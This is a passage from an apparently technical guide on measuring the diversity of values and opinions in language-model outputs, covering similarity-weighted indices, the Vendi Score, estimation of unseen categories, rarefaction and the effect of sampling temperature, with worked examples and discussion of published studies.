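### The Leinster-Cobbold formula

Leinster and Cobbold found a version that is an effective number and works at every order q. The calculation starts with the ordinariness of each category, which is the average similarity between a statement in that category and a statement drawn at random:

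oᵢ = Σ Z(i, j) pⱼ

The sum runs over j. For care, this is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.2, or 0.76. Compassion has the same ordinariness, and liberty's is 0.2. The next step is to average over all the statements:

0.4 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.648

A set of statements is less diverse when its statements are more ordinary on average, so the last step is to take the reciprocal of the average ordinariness. This gives an effective number of 1/0.648, or 1.54. If the similarities were ignored, it would be 2.78.

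These are the numbers at q = 2, where the Leinster-Cobbold number is always 1/(1 − Q). Other orders use other kinds of average, as the Hill numbers do:

D = (Σ pᵢ oᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

At q = 1, where the exponent has no value, the limit is e^(−Σ pᵢ ln oᵢ).

If different categories have nothing in common, each category's ordinariness is just its share, and the formula returns the Hill number. Any similarity above zero makes some categories more ordinary, so including similarities can lower the number but never raise it. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* states the reverse, that the Hill number is always smaller than the Leinster-Cobbold number. Its results contradict this, since its largest Hill number is 6 and its largest Leinster-Cobbold number is below 3.5.

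That study asked each of OpenAI's image models for a picture of Vienna thirty times and recorded the main landmark in each picture. To measure how similar two landmarks are, it counted the links between them in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Including similarity changed which model ranked as most diverse. DALL·E 2, the oldest, had the highest Hill numbers above about q = 1, but GPT Image 1.5, the newest, had the highest Leinster-Cobbold numbers above about q = 1.5.

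Leinster and Cobbold found a similar reversal among butterflies in the Ecuadorian rainforest. One subfamily was at least as diverse in the canopy as in the undergrowth by Hill numbers of every order. When they set the similarity of species in the same genus to 0.5, the undergrowth became more diverse at every order above about 1, because most of the canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus. Leinster and Cobbold admit that the value of 0.5 was arbitrary, but they argue that using zero would also be a choice, and a less realistic one.

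Similarity weighting also reduces the effect of splitting categories. Splitting the largest position on car-free streets in half raises the order-1 number from 2.80 to 3.96, but only to 2.87 if the halves have a similarity of 0.9. A researcher who is unsure whether two statements express the same value can keep them separate, give them a high similarity, and get nearly the same result as merging them would give.

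### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score does without categories and compares individual outputs. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start with a matrix K of the similarities between all pairs of *n* outputs. They divide every entry by *n*, find the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix, and treat them as if they were shares:

Vendi Score = e^(−Σ λ ln λ)

If multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers that aren't all zero gives the same list times some number, that number is an eigenvalue of the matrix. For two statements with a similarity of 0.7, dividing the similarities by 2 gives a matrix with the rows (0.5, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.5). Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (0.85, 0.85), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.15, −0.15), so its eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15. Roughly, the first reflects what the statements have in common and the second reflects how they differ.

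The eigenvalues add up to 1 because every output has a similarity of 1 to itself. None is negative as long as the similarity function meets a technical condition, which cosine similarity does. For the two statements, the eigenvalues 0.85 and 0.15 have an entropy of 0.42, which gives a Vendi Score of 1.53.

Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, explain why eigenvalues can replace shares. If outputs in the same category are identical and outputs in different categories have nothing in common, each category has one nonzero eigenvalue, equal to its share. The Vendi Score is then the order-1 Hill number. Pasarkar and Dieng put the eigenvalues into the general Hill formula to get a Vendi Score for every order.

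### Different answers from the same similarities

For two equally common ideas that are 0.7 alike, the Leinster-Cobbold number is 1.18, while the Vendi score is 1.53. Each idea has an ordinariness of 0.85, so the Leinster-Cobbold number is 1/0.85, or 1.18, at every order. The two methods also differ on the statements about care, compassion and liberty, for which the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.76, 0.20 and 0.04.

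| Order q | Hill number | Leinster-Cobbold | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.05 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.87 | 1.72 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| No upper limit | 2.50 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

At order 2, the Leinster-Cobbold number is one divided by the average similarity of two random statements, while the Vendi Score is one divided by the average *squared* similarity. Squaring turns 0.7 into 0.49, so the Vendi Score treats partly similar statements as more distinct. At order 0, the Vendi Score counts every nonzero eigenvalue in full, however small. This makes order 0 nearly useless for free text, where hardly any two answers have identical embeddings.

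Friedman and Dieng argue that their score reflects whether the features of the outputs vary independently, which the Leinster-Cobbold formula misses. Suppose a model's answers on a new policy appeal to either liberty or fairness, and either support or oppose the policy. The similarity between two answers is 1 if they share both the value and the position, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. One model supports the policy on grounds of liberty half the time and opposes it on grounds of fairness the other half. Another model gives all four combinations equally often.

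For both models, the average similarity is 0.5 and the Leinster-Cobbold number is 2 at every order. The Vendi Score is 2 for the first model and 2.83 for the second. The second model does seem more diverse, since its readers also see arguments against the policy based on liberty and arguments for it based on fairness.

That is a good argument for the Vendi Score when combinations matter. The Leinster-Cobbold number is easier to explain, at least at order 2, and can also be calculated without categories, by averaging the similarity of random pairs of outputs. The two are different measures, so a score of 1.5 from one can't be compared with a score of 1.5 from the other, even if both studies use the same embeddings.

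### The most diverse mixture

When a diversity measure accounts for similarity, equal shares may not be the most diverse mixture. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) describes a pond with two very similar species of frog and one species of newt. Equal shares would make the pond two-thirds frogs, so we would expect the most diverse mixture to be closer to a quarter for each frog species and half for the newts.

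Leinster and Meckes proved that, for any symmetric similarity matrix, at least one mixture maximizes the Leinster-Cobbold number at every order q, and the maximum is the same at every order. This holds even though different orders often rank communities differently. Leinster adds that the maximizing mixture is almost always unique and usually not an equal split.

If care and compassion have a similarity of 0.9 and liberty has no similarity to either, the most diverse mixture is 25.6% care, 25.6% compassion and 48.7% liberty. Each value then has an ordinariness of 0.487. Since these are equal, every kind of average gives 0.487, and the effective number of values is 2.05 for every order of diversity.

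The similarity matrix alone therefore determines which balance of values is the most diverse. This matters if a developer trains a model to raise its diversity score. Training for higher entropy pushes the model toward expressing every value equally often, but with similarity weighting, whoever fills in the matrix sets the target proportions. A developer who gives care and compassion a similarity of 0.9 has in effect decided that the model should appeal to liberty almost twice as often as to care.

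The most diverse mixture can also leave out a category. On the streets question, suppose expansion with exemptions is 0.6 similar to broad expansion and 0.6 similar to keeping current access, while those two have nothing in common. Splitting the answers equally among all three positions gives an order-2 number of 1.67, while splitting them equally between the two sides, without the compromise, gives 2, the maximum. Leaving out the compromise maximizes the score whenever the compromise is at least 0.5 similar to each side. This makes the score a risky target for someone who wants a model to present compromises.

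### Diversity and polarization

Polarization can raise a similarity-weighted score because answers at opposite ends of a scale have the least in common. On a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", a model that gives each extreme half the time has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 4, while a model that gives all five answers equally often has a variance of 2. But the first model has fewer effective answers, 2 compared with 5.

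Whether a similarity-weighted number agrees with the variance depends on how quickly similarity falls with distance. Similarity can fall linearly, by 0.25 with each step along the scale, from 1 for the same answer to 0 for answers at opposite ends. It can also halve with each step. The last two columns give the order-2 Leinster-Cobbold number for each option.

| Answers | Variance | Hill number | Straight line | Halving |
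|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | 4 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| Even spread | 2 | 5 | 1.67 | 2.25 |

The polarized model is more diverse with the straight line and less diverse with halving. Leinster and Cobbold recognize that the conversion from distance to similarity is a choice and suggest plotting the result for a range of conversions. For survey scales, it seems simpler to report the variance and the Hill number side by side. The variance measures how far apart the answers are, and the Hill number measures how many are in use.

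An experiment on simulated survey respondents shows why one of the two isn't enough. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave language models psychological questionnaires and compared the answers with those of 2,058 people. One questionnaire, the Maximization Scale, has six items, each with five possible answers. When Llama 3.1 70B answered without being told whom to imitate, it chose the midpoint 60% of the time and one of the two ends the other 40%.

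The variance of these answers was comparable to that of people's answers, but the entropy was only 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for people. A researcher who checked only the variance would have missed this difference. Bits use base-2 logarithms, so the effective numbers are 2^1.24 and 2^2.20, or about 2.4 and 4.6 answers per item. Lee and Wang then gave the model real people's answers to a personality questionnaire and asked it to respond as each person. This raised the entropy to 2.01 bits, or about 4.0 effective answers per item.

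A researcher who looks only at variance can miss such a collapse. In an invented example, shares of 20/0/60/0/20 and 15/20/30/20/15 both have a variance of 1.6, because the first set's larger extremes make up for its empty second and fourth answers. The order-1 Hill numbers are far apart, at 2.6 and 4.8, but the order-2 Leinster-Cobbold numbers, with the straight-line similarities, are close, at 1.47 and 1.55. A researcher who used only this similarity-weighted score could easily miss the collapse too.

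### Where the similarities come from

On a survey scale, the order of the answers gives some guide to their similarity. For free text, most researchers use the cosine similarity of embeddings. Leinster and Cobbold stress that similarity depends on which characteristics matter for the question. Strains of the malaria parasite look almost identical if a biologist compares their whole genomes, but a biologist who wants to know how the immune system will react should compare only the relevant genes. Comparing embeddings is more like comparing whole genomes, because embeddings reflect topic, wording and style as well as the position someone takes, and a researcher who studies values mostly wants to compare positions.

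In Wright and colleagues' example, a claim about Claude Shannon and its negation have a cosine similarity of 0.94. If a model asserted the claim in half its answers and denied it in the other half, the Leinster-Cobbold number would be 1.03 and the Vendi Score 1.14, both close to the score of 1 for complete agreement. If the claim about quantum theory replaced the negation, the similarity would be 0.805 and the scores would rise to 1.11 and 1.38. With these embeddings, a claim on a different subject therefore adds more diversity than a contradictory claim on the same subject.

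Answers to the same prompt also have a high baseline similarity, whatever their content. *Artificial Hivemind*, the paper that reported two clusters of metaphors for time, used a cosine similarity of 0.8 as its threshold for convergence. In its comparison set of answers to different prompts, the median similarity was about 0.11, and about one pair in 2,000 passed the threshold. But answers to different prompts, such as a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen in the air, are bound to differ, so this is a weak comparison.

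*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* uses a stricter comparison, between answers that give different ideas for the same prompt. One answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs in the original paper's data in two ways. For 50 prompts, they clustered the embeddings and paired answers from different clusters. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer, with a hundred answers per prompt.

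| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labeled ideas | 0.70 | 20% |

In the original paper, 61% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs that express different ideas, so the models' answers seem to be more alike than the shared prompt requires. But a similarity above 0.8 is weak evidence that any two particular answers express the same idea.

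The floor of 0.70 to 0.72 may be too high, because it comes from models' answers and includes any style the models share. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style adds almost nothing when the prompts differ, but they couldn't test its effect when the prompt is the same, which would take answers from people. They tried to collect such answers for three prompts but didn't use the submissions, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

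A high minimum similarity between answers severely limits a similarity-weighted score. If every pair of answers has a similarity of at least 0.7, every answer has an ordinariness of at least 0.7, and the Leinster-Cobbold number can't exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, however many different ideas the model expresses.

One of Leinster and Cobbold's conversions avoids this problem. The researcher picks a distance beyond which two items count as wholly different, and stretches the remaining similarities to fill the range from 0 to 1. If a cosine similarity of 0.7 becomes 0, then 0.85 becomes 0.5 and 0.9 becomes 0.67. The researcher would have to measure this cutoff separately for each kind of prompt, because in Schaeffer and colleagues' data the median similarity between different clusters was above 0.7 for 30 of the 50 prompts and below it for the rest. Setting the lowest similarities to zero can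 also give the similarity matrix negative eigenvalues, which the Vendi Score doesn't allow.

Moving the floor doesn't help with negation, since a claim and its denial would still have a similarity of 0.8 after the conversion. For values, it would be better to have people judge how similar a set of statements are, then check which automatic measure comes closest to their judgments. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend this kind of test. They note that in an earlier one, embeddings were the best automatic measure of differences in content, though still worse than human raters. Nobody has repeated that test with current embedding models and the open-ended prompts that researchers now use.

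### Sixteen models and 1.69 voices

The choice of floor strongly affects a striking result obtained with the Vendi Score. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models from ten families to interpret psychotherapy cases, a task they chose because therapists can reasonably read the same case differently. A psychotherapist on the team wrote 15 short case descriptions in Spanish, covering depression, trauma, substance abuse and relationship conflicts.

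Each model played an experienced supervisor writing to a less experienced therapist. It chose one or more of ten therapeutic frameworks, such as psychodynamic or cognitive-behavioral, and wrote 600 to 800 words under a fixed set of headings. The models answered separately, at a temperature of 0.4. Each handled every case 30 times, with the frameworks listed in varying orders. Removing failed and garbled outputs left 7,082 interpretations. For each of the 450 runs, the researchers embedded the models' texts and calculated the Vendi Score.

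The scores averaged 1.69 and ranged from 1.52 to 1.91. For comparison, the researchers drew 16 interpretations of the same case by a single model, which scored 1.43 on average. The single model's texts came from runs with different framework orders, which probably added some variety, so the true gap may be larger than 0.26. Even so, they conclude that the number of models in a panel is a poor guide to the number of perspectives it offers.

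The texts were alike. Each model's average dissimilarity to the others in its run was between 0.082 and 0.118, an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. This average nearly determines the Vendi Score. If every pair of *n* statements has the same similarity *s*, one eigenvalue is (1 + (n − 1)s)/n and the other n − 1 are (1 − s)/n. For sixteen statements with a similarity of 0.9, the large eigenvalue is 0.906 and the score is 1.76. In the study, the largest eigenvalue averaged 0.91.

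The result therefore depends on what a similarity of 0.9 means for texts like these. Sixteen statements with a similarity of 0.7 between every pair, the typical figure for different ideas in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, would score 3.88. The typical figure is probably higher for the therapy texts, since they are long, describe the same patient and follow the same outline. If two wholly different readings of a case typically had a similarity of 0.85, sixteen different readings would score only 2.20, and a score of 1.69 would be much weaker evidence of consensus. Vega-Barbas and colleagues didn't measure how similar different readings are, so the size of this effect is unknown.

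Two checks by Vega-Barbas and colleagues suggest that the score may be missing differences in interpretation. In a typical run, about 31% of the models chose a different framework from the most common one. Yet the score averaged 1.70 in the quarter of runs with the least agreement on a framework and 1.64 in the quarter with the most. They take this as evidence that the list of frameworks didn't cause the convergence. It could also mean that the embeddings barely distinguish interpretations based on childhood attachment from those based on habits of thought.

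The other check compared scores across the cases. The psychotherapist had written seven of them to allow several readings, so their interpretations should have been more diverse. Their scores averaged 1.675, slightly less than the 1.695 for six cases meant to be hard to interpret within one shared framework. Scores varied more with the kind of problem, from 1.63 for trauma to 1.77 for depression. Vega-Barbas and colleagues acknowledge that either the score or the labels could be wrong, because nobody independently checked which cases were open to several readings.

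They also say the Vendi Score means the same thing for any panel size, which would let a designer compare five models with twenty. This is true only when the texts are all identical or all wholly different. If every pair of texts has a similarity of 0.9, five texts score 1.48 and twenty score 1.81, although the added texts are no more distinctive than the first five. The comparison between the panel and a single model avoids this problem because both used about sixteen texts.

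That comparison is the most useful part of the study because the format and the patient were also the same in both sets of texts. By this measure, mixing sixteen models added little to the variety that one model produces on its own. To find out how much variety was possible, the researchers could ask therapists from different schools of therapy to interpret the same cases under the same headings, and calculate the same score for their texts.

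## Values the sample has not yet shown

The formulas so far treat the shares in a sample as the source's true shares. In practice, a researcher has a few dozen or a few hundred statements, which will usually miss a value that the model expresses once in a thousand answers. Leinster describes two surveys, one with 10 species among 50 individuals and another with 18 among 100. Because the second survey covered twice as many individuals, it isn't clear which community is more diverse.

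If a category has a share of p, the chance that *n* independent statements all miss it is (1 − p)^n. With S categories in total, the expected number that appear in the sample is

S − Σ (1 − p)^n

Suppose one model expresses 5 positions equally often and another expresses 50 equally often. The order-1 numbers in the table come from the average entropy of samples of each size.

| | 5 positions | 50 positions | Ratio |
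|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Seen in 20 statements | 4.9 | 16.6 | 3.4 |
| Order-1 number, 20 statements | 4.5 | 15.7 | 3.5 |
| Seen in 100 statements | 5.0 | 43.4 | 8.7 |
| Order-1 number, 100 statements | 4.9 | 37.8 | 7.7 |

Twenty statements include nearly all of the first model's positions but only a third of the second's. A tenfold difference in the number of positions therefore appears to be about threefold when both models get the same number of prompts.

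Sampling can also make two equally rich communities appear to differ in richness. *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Taxonomic and Phylogenetic Diversity* (Gotelli, Chao and Colwell, 2024) describes two woodlands with 20 tree species each. In the first, all species are equally common, and two samples of 20 trees contained 15 and 13 species. In the second, one species makes up 81% of the trees, and two samples of 20 trees contained only 3 and 4 species.

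### The bias of estimated entropy

Entropy calculated from a sample is too low on average, unless the source has only one category. *Empirical Estimation of Information Measures* traces this to the curve −p ln p, where p is a category's share, which bends downward. Because of the bend, errors in the shares don't cancel out. An overestimate of p and an equally large underestimate give values of −p ln p that average less than the true value.

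For large samples, the average error is about

−(S − 1)/2n

With 5 positions and 20 statements, the formula gives −0.10, close to the exact value of −0.107. But *Bias in O-Information Estimation* points out that the approximation requires a sample large enough to contain every category many times. For ten statements from a source with 100 equally common categories, the formula gives −4.95, which is larger in magnitude than the source's entire entropy of 4.61.

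A researcher also rarely knows S. The standard Miller-Madow correction adds (k − 1)/2n to the estimate, where k is the number of categories in the sample. For the model with 50 positions, 20 statements contain 16.6 categories on average, so the correction adds 0.39, but the actual shortfall is 1.16. Paninski (2003) warned that estimates from small samples will probably stay biased even after such corrections, and that the usual confidence intervals drastically understate the error.

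The moral dilemmas that Russo and colleagues studied show how uncertain a correction can be. With 32 human judgments per dilemma and 60 possible values, the formula gives an error of −59/64, or about −0.92. Correcting for it would raise the human average from 10.3 effective values per dilemma to about 26. That figure isn't credible, because many of the 60 values are irrelevant to a given dilemma and one judgment can mention several values. If 30 values were relevant to a dilemma and each judgment mentioned three, the error would be −29/192, and the corrected number would be about 12. This estimate still treats the values in one judgment as independent, which they probably aren't.

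People's judgments were more varied than the models', so samples of equal size probably missed more of people's values. The true gap between people and models on a single dilemma is therefore probably wider than 10.3 to 6.6, though it is harder to judge how much wider. Pooling all the dilemmas gives enough judgments to make this sampling error negligible.

### Estimating what is missing

The categories that appear only once or twice in a sample provide most of the information about those that don't appear. If many have appeared only once, more statements would probably reveal new ones, whereas few are likely to be missing if nearly every category has appeared many times.

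The statistician Anne Chao turned this idea into an estimate of richness now called Chao1. Let f₁ be the number of categories seen once, f₂ the number seen twice, and f₀ the unknown number not seen. Suppose all the rare categories are equally common, and a sample of this size contains each of them λ times on average. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, then gives approximately

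f₁ = λf₀ and f₂ = λ²f₀/2

Squaring the first and dividing by twice the second removes λ:

f₀ = f₁²/(2f₂)

Chao1 adds an estimate of the number of unseen categories to the number already seen. If the rare categories differ in how common they are, the true number of unseen categories tends to be higher than this estimate, so Chao1 is best read as a minimum.

Suppose a researcher collects 100 statements and finds 10 categories once, 5 twice, and 9 more often. The sample contains 24 categories, and the estimated number of unseen categories is 10²/(2 × 5), or 10. The source therefore has at least about 34 categories.

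Sample coverage answers a different question. It is the share of the source's full output that belongs to categories already seen. To get a rough estimate, imagine removing one statement at random from the sample. The chance that it was the only one in its category is f₁/n, which is also roughly the chance that the next statement will belong to a new category. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this reasoning while breaking codes in the Second World War. Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage‐based rarefaction and extrapolation*, use a more accurate version:

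C = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

For the hundred statements, the estimated coverage is 1 − 0.10 × 990/1,000, or about 0.90. The sample may lack 10 of 34 categories, but together those 10 make up only about a tenth of what the model says, so a user would seldom encounter any one of them.

Coverage can also improve estimates of entropy. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, using five language models with up to 12 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions. They grouped a model's answers by meaning and compared the entropy of 10 answers, a common sample size in such work, with that of 100. The estimate from 10 answers was too low on average.

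The correction reduces the observed shares to leave room for unseen meanings, then gives extra weight to the rare meanings in the sample to stand in for the missing ones. It reduced the mean squared error for every model on every set of questions. For one Mistral model on biomedical questions, the error fell from 2.04 to 0.73, so the corrected figures still had substantial errors. The hundred answers used as the benchmark must also have missed some rare meanings.

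### Equal size or equal coverage

To compare two sources without estimating the true diversity of each, researchers can cut the samples down until they are comparable. Ecologists call this rarefaction. The traditional method reduces the larger sample to the size of the smaller one and averages the result over many random draws. For richness, an exact formula gives this average without any random draws.

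This removes the advantage of a larger sample, but it doesn't make the samples equally complete, as the models with 5 and 50 positions show. Chao and Jost propose cutting samples to equal coverage instead. When a source's categories are equally common, coverage is the fraction of categories seen. At 90% coverage, the first model would show 4.5 positions and the second 45, which preserves the true ratio of ten. Reaching that coverage takes about 11 statements from the first model and 114 from the second.

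The choice makes a large difference in real data. Chao and Jost published beetle counts from two forest sites in Costa Rica, one with old trees and one that had regrown after clearing. Both kinds of rarefaction can be calculated from those counts.

| | Regrown forest | Old forest |
|---|---|---|
| Beetles | 976 | 237 |
| Species seen | 140 | 112 |
| Estimated coverage | 93% | 65% |
| Species in 237 beetles | 70 | 112 |
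| Species at 65% coverage | 31 | 112 |

The regrown forest has the higher raw species count, but in equal samples of 237 beetles, the old forest has 1.6 times as many species. A sample of that size covers about 85% of the regrown forest's community but only 65% of the old forest's. In the regrown forest, 55 beetles are enough to reach 65% coverage, and at that coverage the old forest has 3.6 times as many species.

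Chao and Jost found that their method gives less biased comparisons of richness and throws away less data. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021), in *A conceptual guide to measuring species diversity*, likewise conclude that comparing Hill numbers at equal coverage gives more robust results than using equal effort or traditional rarefaction. Wright and colleagues followed this advice when they compared models' factual claims.

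Equal coverage is the better default for comparing what two models can express, but it isn't always the right choice. If each student in a class of thirty asks a model once, a teacher who wants to know how many positions the class will see needs the number for thirty answers, however incomplete that sample is. Equal coverage also leaves out the rarest output. At 65% coverage, about a third of each source's output belongs to categories outside the comparison. When comparing models' values, those categories could include most minority views.

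### Which scores depend on sample size

Small samples bias richness the most and the order-2 number the least. According to Gotelli and colleagues, statistical corrections can remove most of the bias at order 1 and nearly all of it at order 2, but for richness they usually give only a lower bound.

The order-2 correction is simple. The sum Σp² is the chance that two random statements fall in the same category, but calculating it directly from a sample includes pairs in which a statement is matched with itself. Leaving those pairs out gives

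Σ X(X − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where X is the number of statements in a category. One divided by this is the corrected order-2 number. With 20 statements from the model with 50 positions, the direct calculation of Σp² averages 0.069, which corresponds to 14.5 effective positions. The corrected one averages 0.02, which corresponds to the true 50. A single sample can still be far off, since its 190 pairs contain only about four matches.

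Mean pairwise distance needs no correction for sample size, because every pair of different statements in the sample is a random pair from the source. The average distance therefore doesn't systematically rise or fall as the sample grows, though it is less precise in a small sample. The Vendi Score depends on sample size because its similarity matrix includes each statement's similarity to itself, and these entries matter more in a small matrix. Cluster counts also depend on sample size, since more statements can reveal more clusters.

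*More Is Not More* compares ways of simulating opinions that produce 15, 20 or 60 responses per question. For cluster counts and the Vendi Score, it subsamples the extracted opinions to the smallest number in each comparison and averages the results over 30 draws. For mean pairwise distance, it uses all the opinions. The subsampling equalizes sample size rather than coverage, so it may still understate the larger differences.

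The same study shows how much a sample can miss. It randomly split the opinions from a single setup into halves, and about 30% of the clusters in one half had no close match in the other. A researcher who didn't know the halves came from the same model and prompt could easily have mistaken this for a difference between two sources.

### Sampling a model instead of a forest

A researcher can usually sample a model again, whereas an ecologist may get only one field season, so the main limit is the budget. Rarer values require larger samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing a value with a share of 1%, a researcher needs about 300 independent statements, and for a share of 0.1%, about 3,000.

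Chao and Jost suggest sampling until the estimated coverage reaches a target, which suits models well. A researcher could stop at 95% coverage for each model, using few prompts for a repetitive model and many for a varied one, and compare the results without discarding any responses. When comparing models with people, a researcher usually can't extend an old survey or an archived discussion to reach the target.

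Statements from the same answer also aren't independent draws. A model that brings up fairness in its first sentence may well return to it in the third. Ecologists have the same problem with plants that grow in clumps, for which ordinary rarefaction overestimates richness. Gotelli and colleagues recommend recording only whether each species occurs in each plot. For a model, each answer can serve as a plot. Then f₁ becomes the number of values found in exactly one answer, and f₂ the number found in exactly two.

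### False one-off categories

The estimates of unseen diversity assume that a category seen once is real. In text, it may instead be a paraphrase that the clustering failed to match, or a garbled sentence that matches nothing. Suppose that ten of the earlier hundred statements belong in large categories but are each wrongly placed in a category of their own. The number of categories seen once rises from 10 to 20, and the estimate of unseen categories quadruples from 10 to 40, because the formula squares f₁. The Chao1 estimate of total richness more than doubles, from 34 to 74, and estimated coverage falls from 0.90 to 0.80.

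Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, reanalyzed 9,988 genetic sequences of viruses from pig feces. Of the 8,833 categories in the data, 8,025 occurred only once, and the Chao1 estimate of the total number of categories was 62,057. Chiu and Chao suspected that most of the categories seen once came from sequencing errors, so they estimated the true number of such categories from those seen two, three and four times, which errors affect less. This gave 2,831 and lowered the Chao1 estimate to 10,261.

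A higher order gives some protection against errors, but not when they are this common. Categories seen once add nothing to Σ X(X − 1), but they still increase n, which raises the order-2 estimate. From the published counts, that estimate is about 27,800 with all the categories seen once and 6,404 with the corrected number of them.

Such errors are common in language research. About 14% of the claims that Wright and colleagues' method left out of a cluster should have been in it. Missed matches also distort comparisons at equal coverage if they are more frequent for one model than for another. A model that words the same claim in many ways would produce more false one-offs and so appear less completely sampled. Rarefaction would then keep more of its statements, including those in false categories, and make it appear more diverse. McCabe and colleagues note that such errors can raise estimated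 entropy while small samples lower it, so the final figure could be too high or too low.

Drawing more samples can help detect old values that have been miscounted as new ones. Chiu and Chao simulated communities of 2,000 species and gave each individual a 10% chance of being mistaken for a new species. The number of species seen only once kept rising as the sample grew, whereas without these errors it eventually fell, because further individuals of the same species turned up. A researcher can run the same check on a model by generating more answers, although a rising count might also mean that the sample is still too small. Reading a random selection of the values seen only once would then show how many are new and how many are old ones in different words.

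## How prompts and temperature change the number

Collecting more answers gives a better estimate of what a model expresses under one set of conditions. Changing the conditions can change the true number, even though the model is the same. The simplest condition to change is the temperature.

Each time a language model adds a word or word fragment to its answer, it first gives every candidate a probability. The temperature T adjusts these probabilities before the draw:

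new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

The sum runs over all candidates, so the new probabilities add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely candidates, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even.

Suppose a model answers the question about car-free streets with a single letter. It chooses broad expansion with probability 0.90, expansion with exemptions with probability 0.08, and current access with probability 0.02, which gives an order-1 effective number of 1.46. At a temperature of 2, the formula takes the square root of each probability, giving 0.949, 0.283 and 0.141. Dividing these by their sum, 1.373, gives shares of 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, and the effective number rises to 2.26. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares the original probabilities before dividing by their sum, and the effective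 number falls to 1.05.

The table compares this model with one whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Temperature | 90/8/2 | 50/30/20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 2.35 |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 2.26 | 2.95 |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 adds about 0.8 to the more even model's effective number and less than 0.2 to the other's. Raising it from 1 to 2 increases the less even model's number more than the other's. Temperature has little effect on a model that almost always gives the same answer. If three answers have probabilities of 0.9998, 0.0001 and 0.0001 at temperature 1, the effective number at temperature 2 is still only 1.12.

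Temperature also affects how many answers a researcher needs. In a hundred answers from the 90/8/2 model, the rarest position has an 87% chance of appearing at least once at a temperature of 1, but only a 5% chance at 0.5.

Many systems also apply a cutoff called top-p, which removes unlikely candidates before the draw. With a cutoff of 0.95, the system keeps the most likely candidates until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95. For the 90/8/2 model at a temperature of 1, that leaves two positions, and the third never appears no matter how many answers the researcher collects. Studies should report the cutoff along with the temperature.

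### A side effect on the average answer

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the options have an order, raising the temperature changes the average answer as well as the spread. It makes the probabilities more even, which moves the average toward the middle of the scale. If we number the three positions on car-free streets from 1 (broad expansion) to 3 (current access), the 90/8/2 model's average answer is 1.12 at a temperature of 1 and 1.41 at a temperature of 2. A researcher who raises the temperature only to get more varied answers therefore also makes the model seem less favorable to car-free streets.

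Their correction multiplies each p^(1/T) by e^(βr), where r is the option's number on the scale, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. They choose β so that the average answer stays the same as at a temperature of 1. For the 90/8/2 model at a temperature of 2, β is about −1.09 and the shares become 0.895, 0.090 and 0.015. The effective number is 1.46, also unchanged. In this example, nearly all the diversity that the higher temperature added came from moving the average.

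Answers have more room to spread when their average is nearer the middle of the scale or the scale is longer. Abels and colleagues tested the correction on World Values Survey questions, some with ten-point scales, for ten countries. The variance of the models' answers was originally far below that of people's answers. The correction brought it much closer without changing the average answers. The method needs human data because the researchers set the temperature for each question using people's answers to the other questions.

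### Different words for the same opinion

Temperature changes the probabilities of words, and in free text many wordings can express the same opinion, whereas a letter on a questionnaire stands for one position. Suppose the first word of an answer settles which side the model takes, and there are ten possible first words, each with a probability of 0.10. Nine lead to support for car-free streets and one leads to opposition. Temperature can't change these probabilities because they are equal, so the effective number of opinions stays at 1.38. If the model had answered with a letter, a temperature of 2 would have changed the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, and raised the effective number to 1.75.

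The effect can also be larger in free text than on a questionnaire. Suppose supporting answers all start with the same word, which has a probability of 0.90, while opposing answers start with any of ten words, each with a probability of 0.01. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 then increases the share of opposing answers from 10% to 51%. A researcher therefore can't work out the effect on opinions from the temperature alone, and has to sample answers at each setting.

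### Why experiments on temperature disagree

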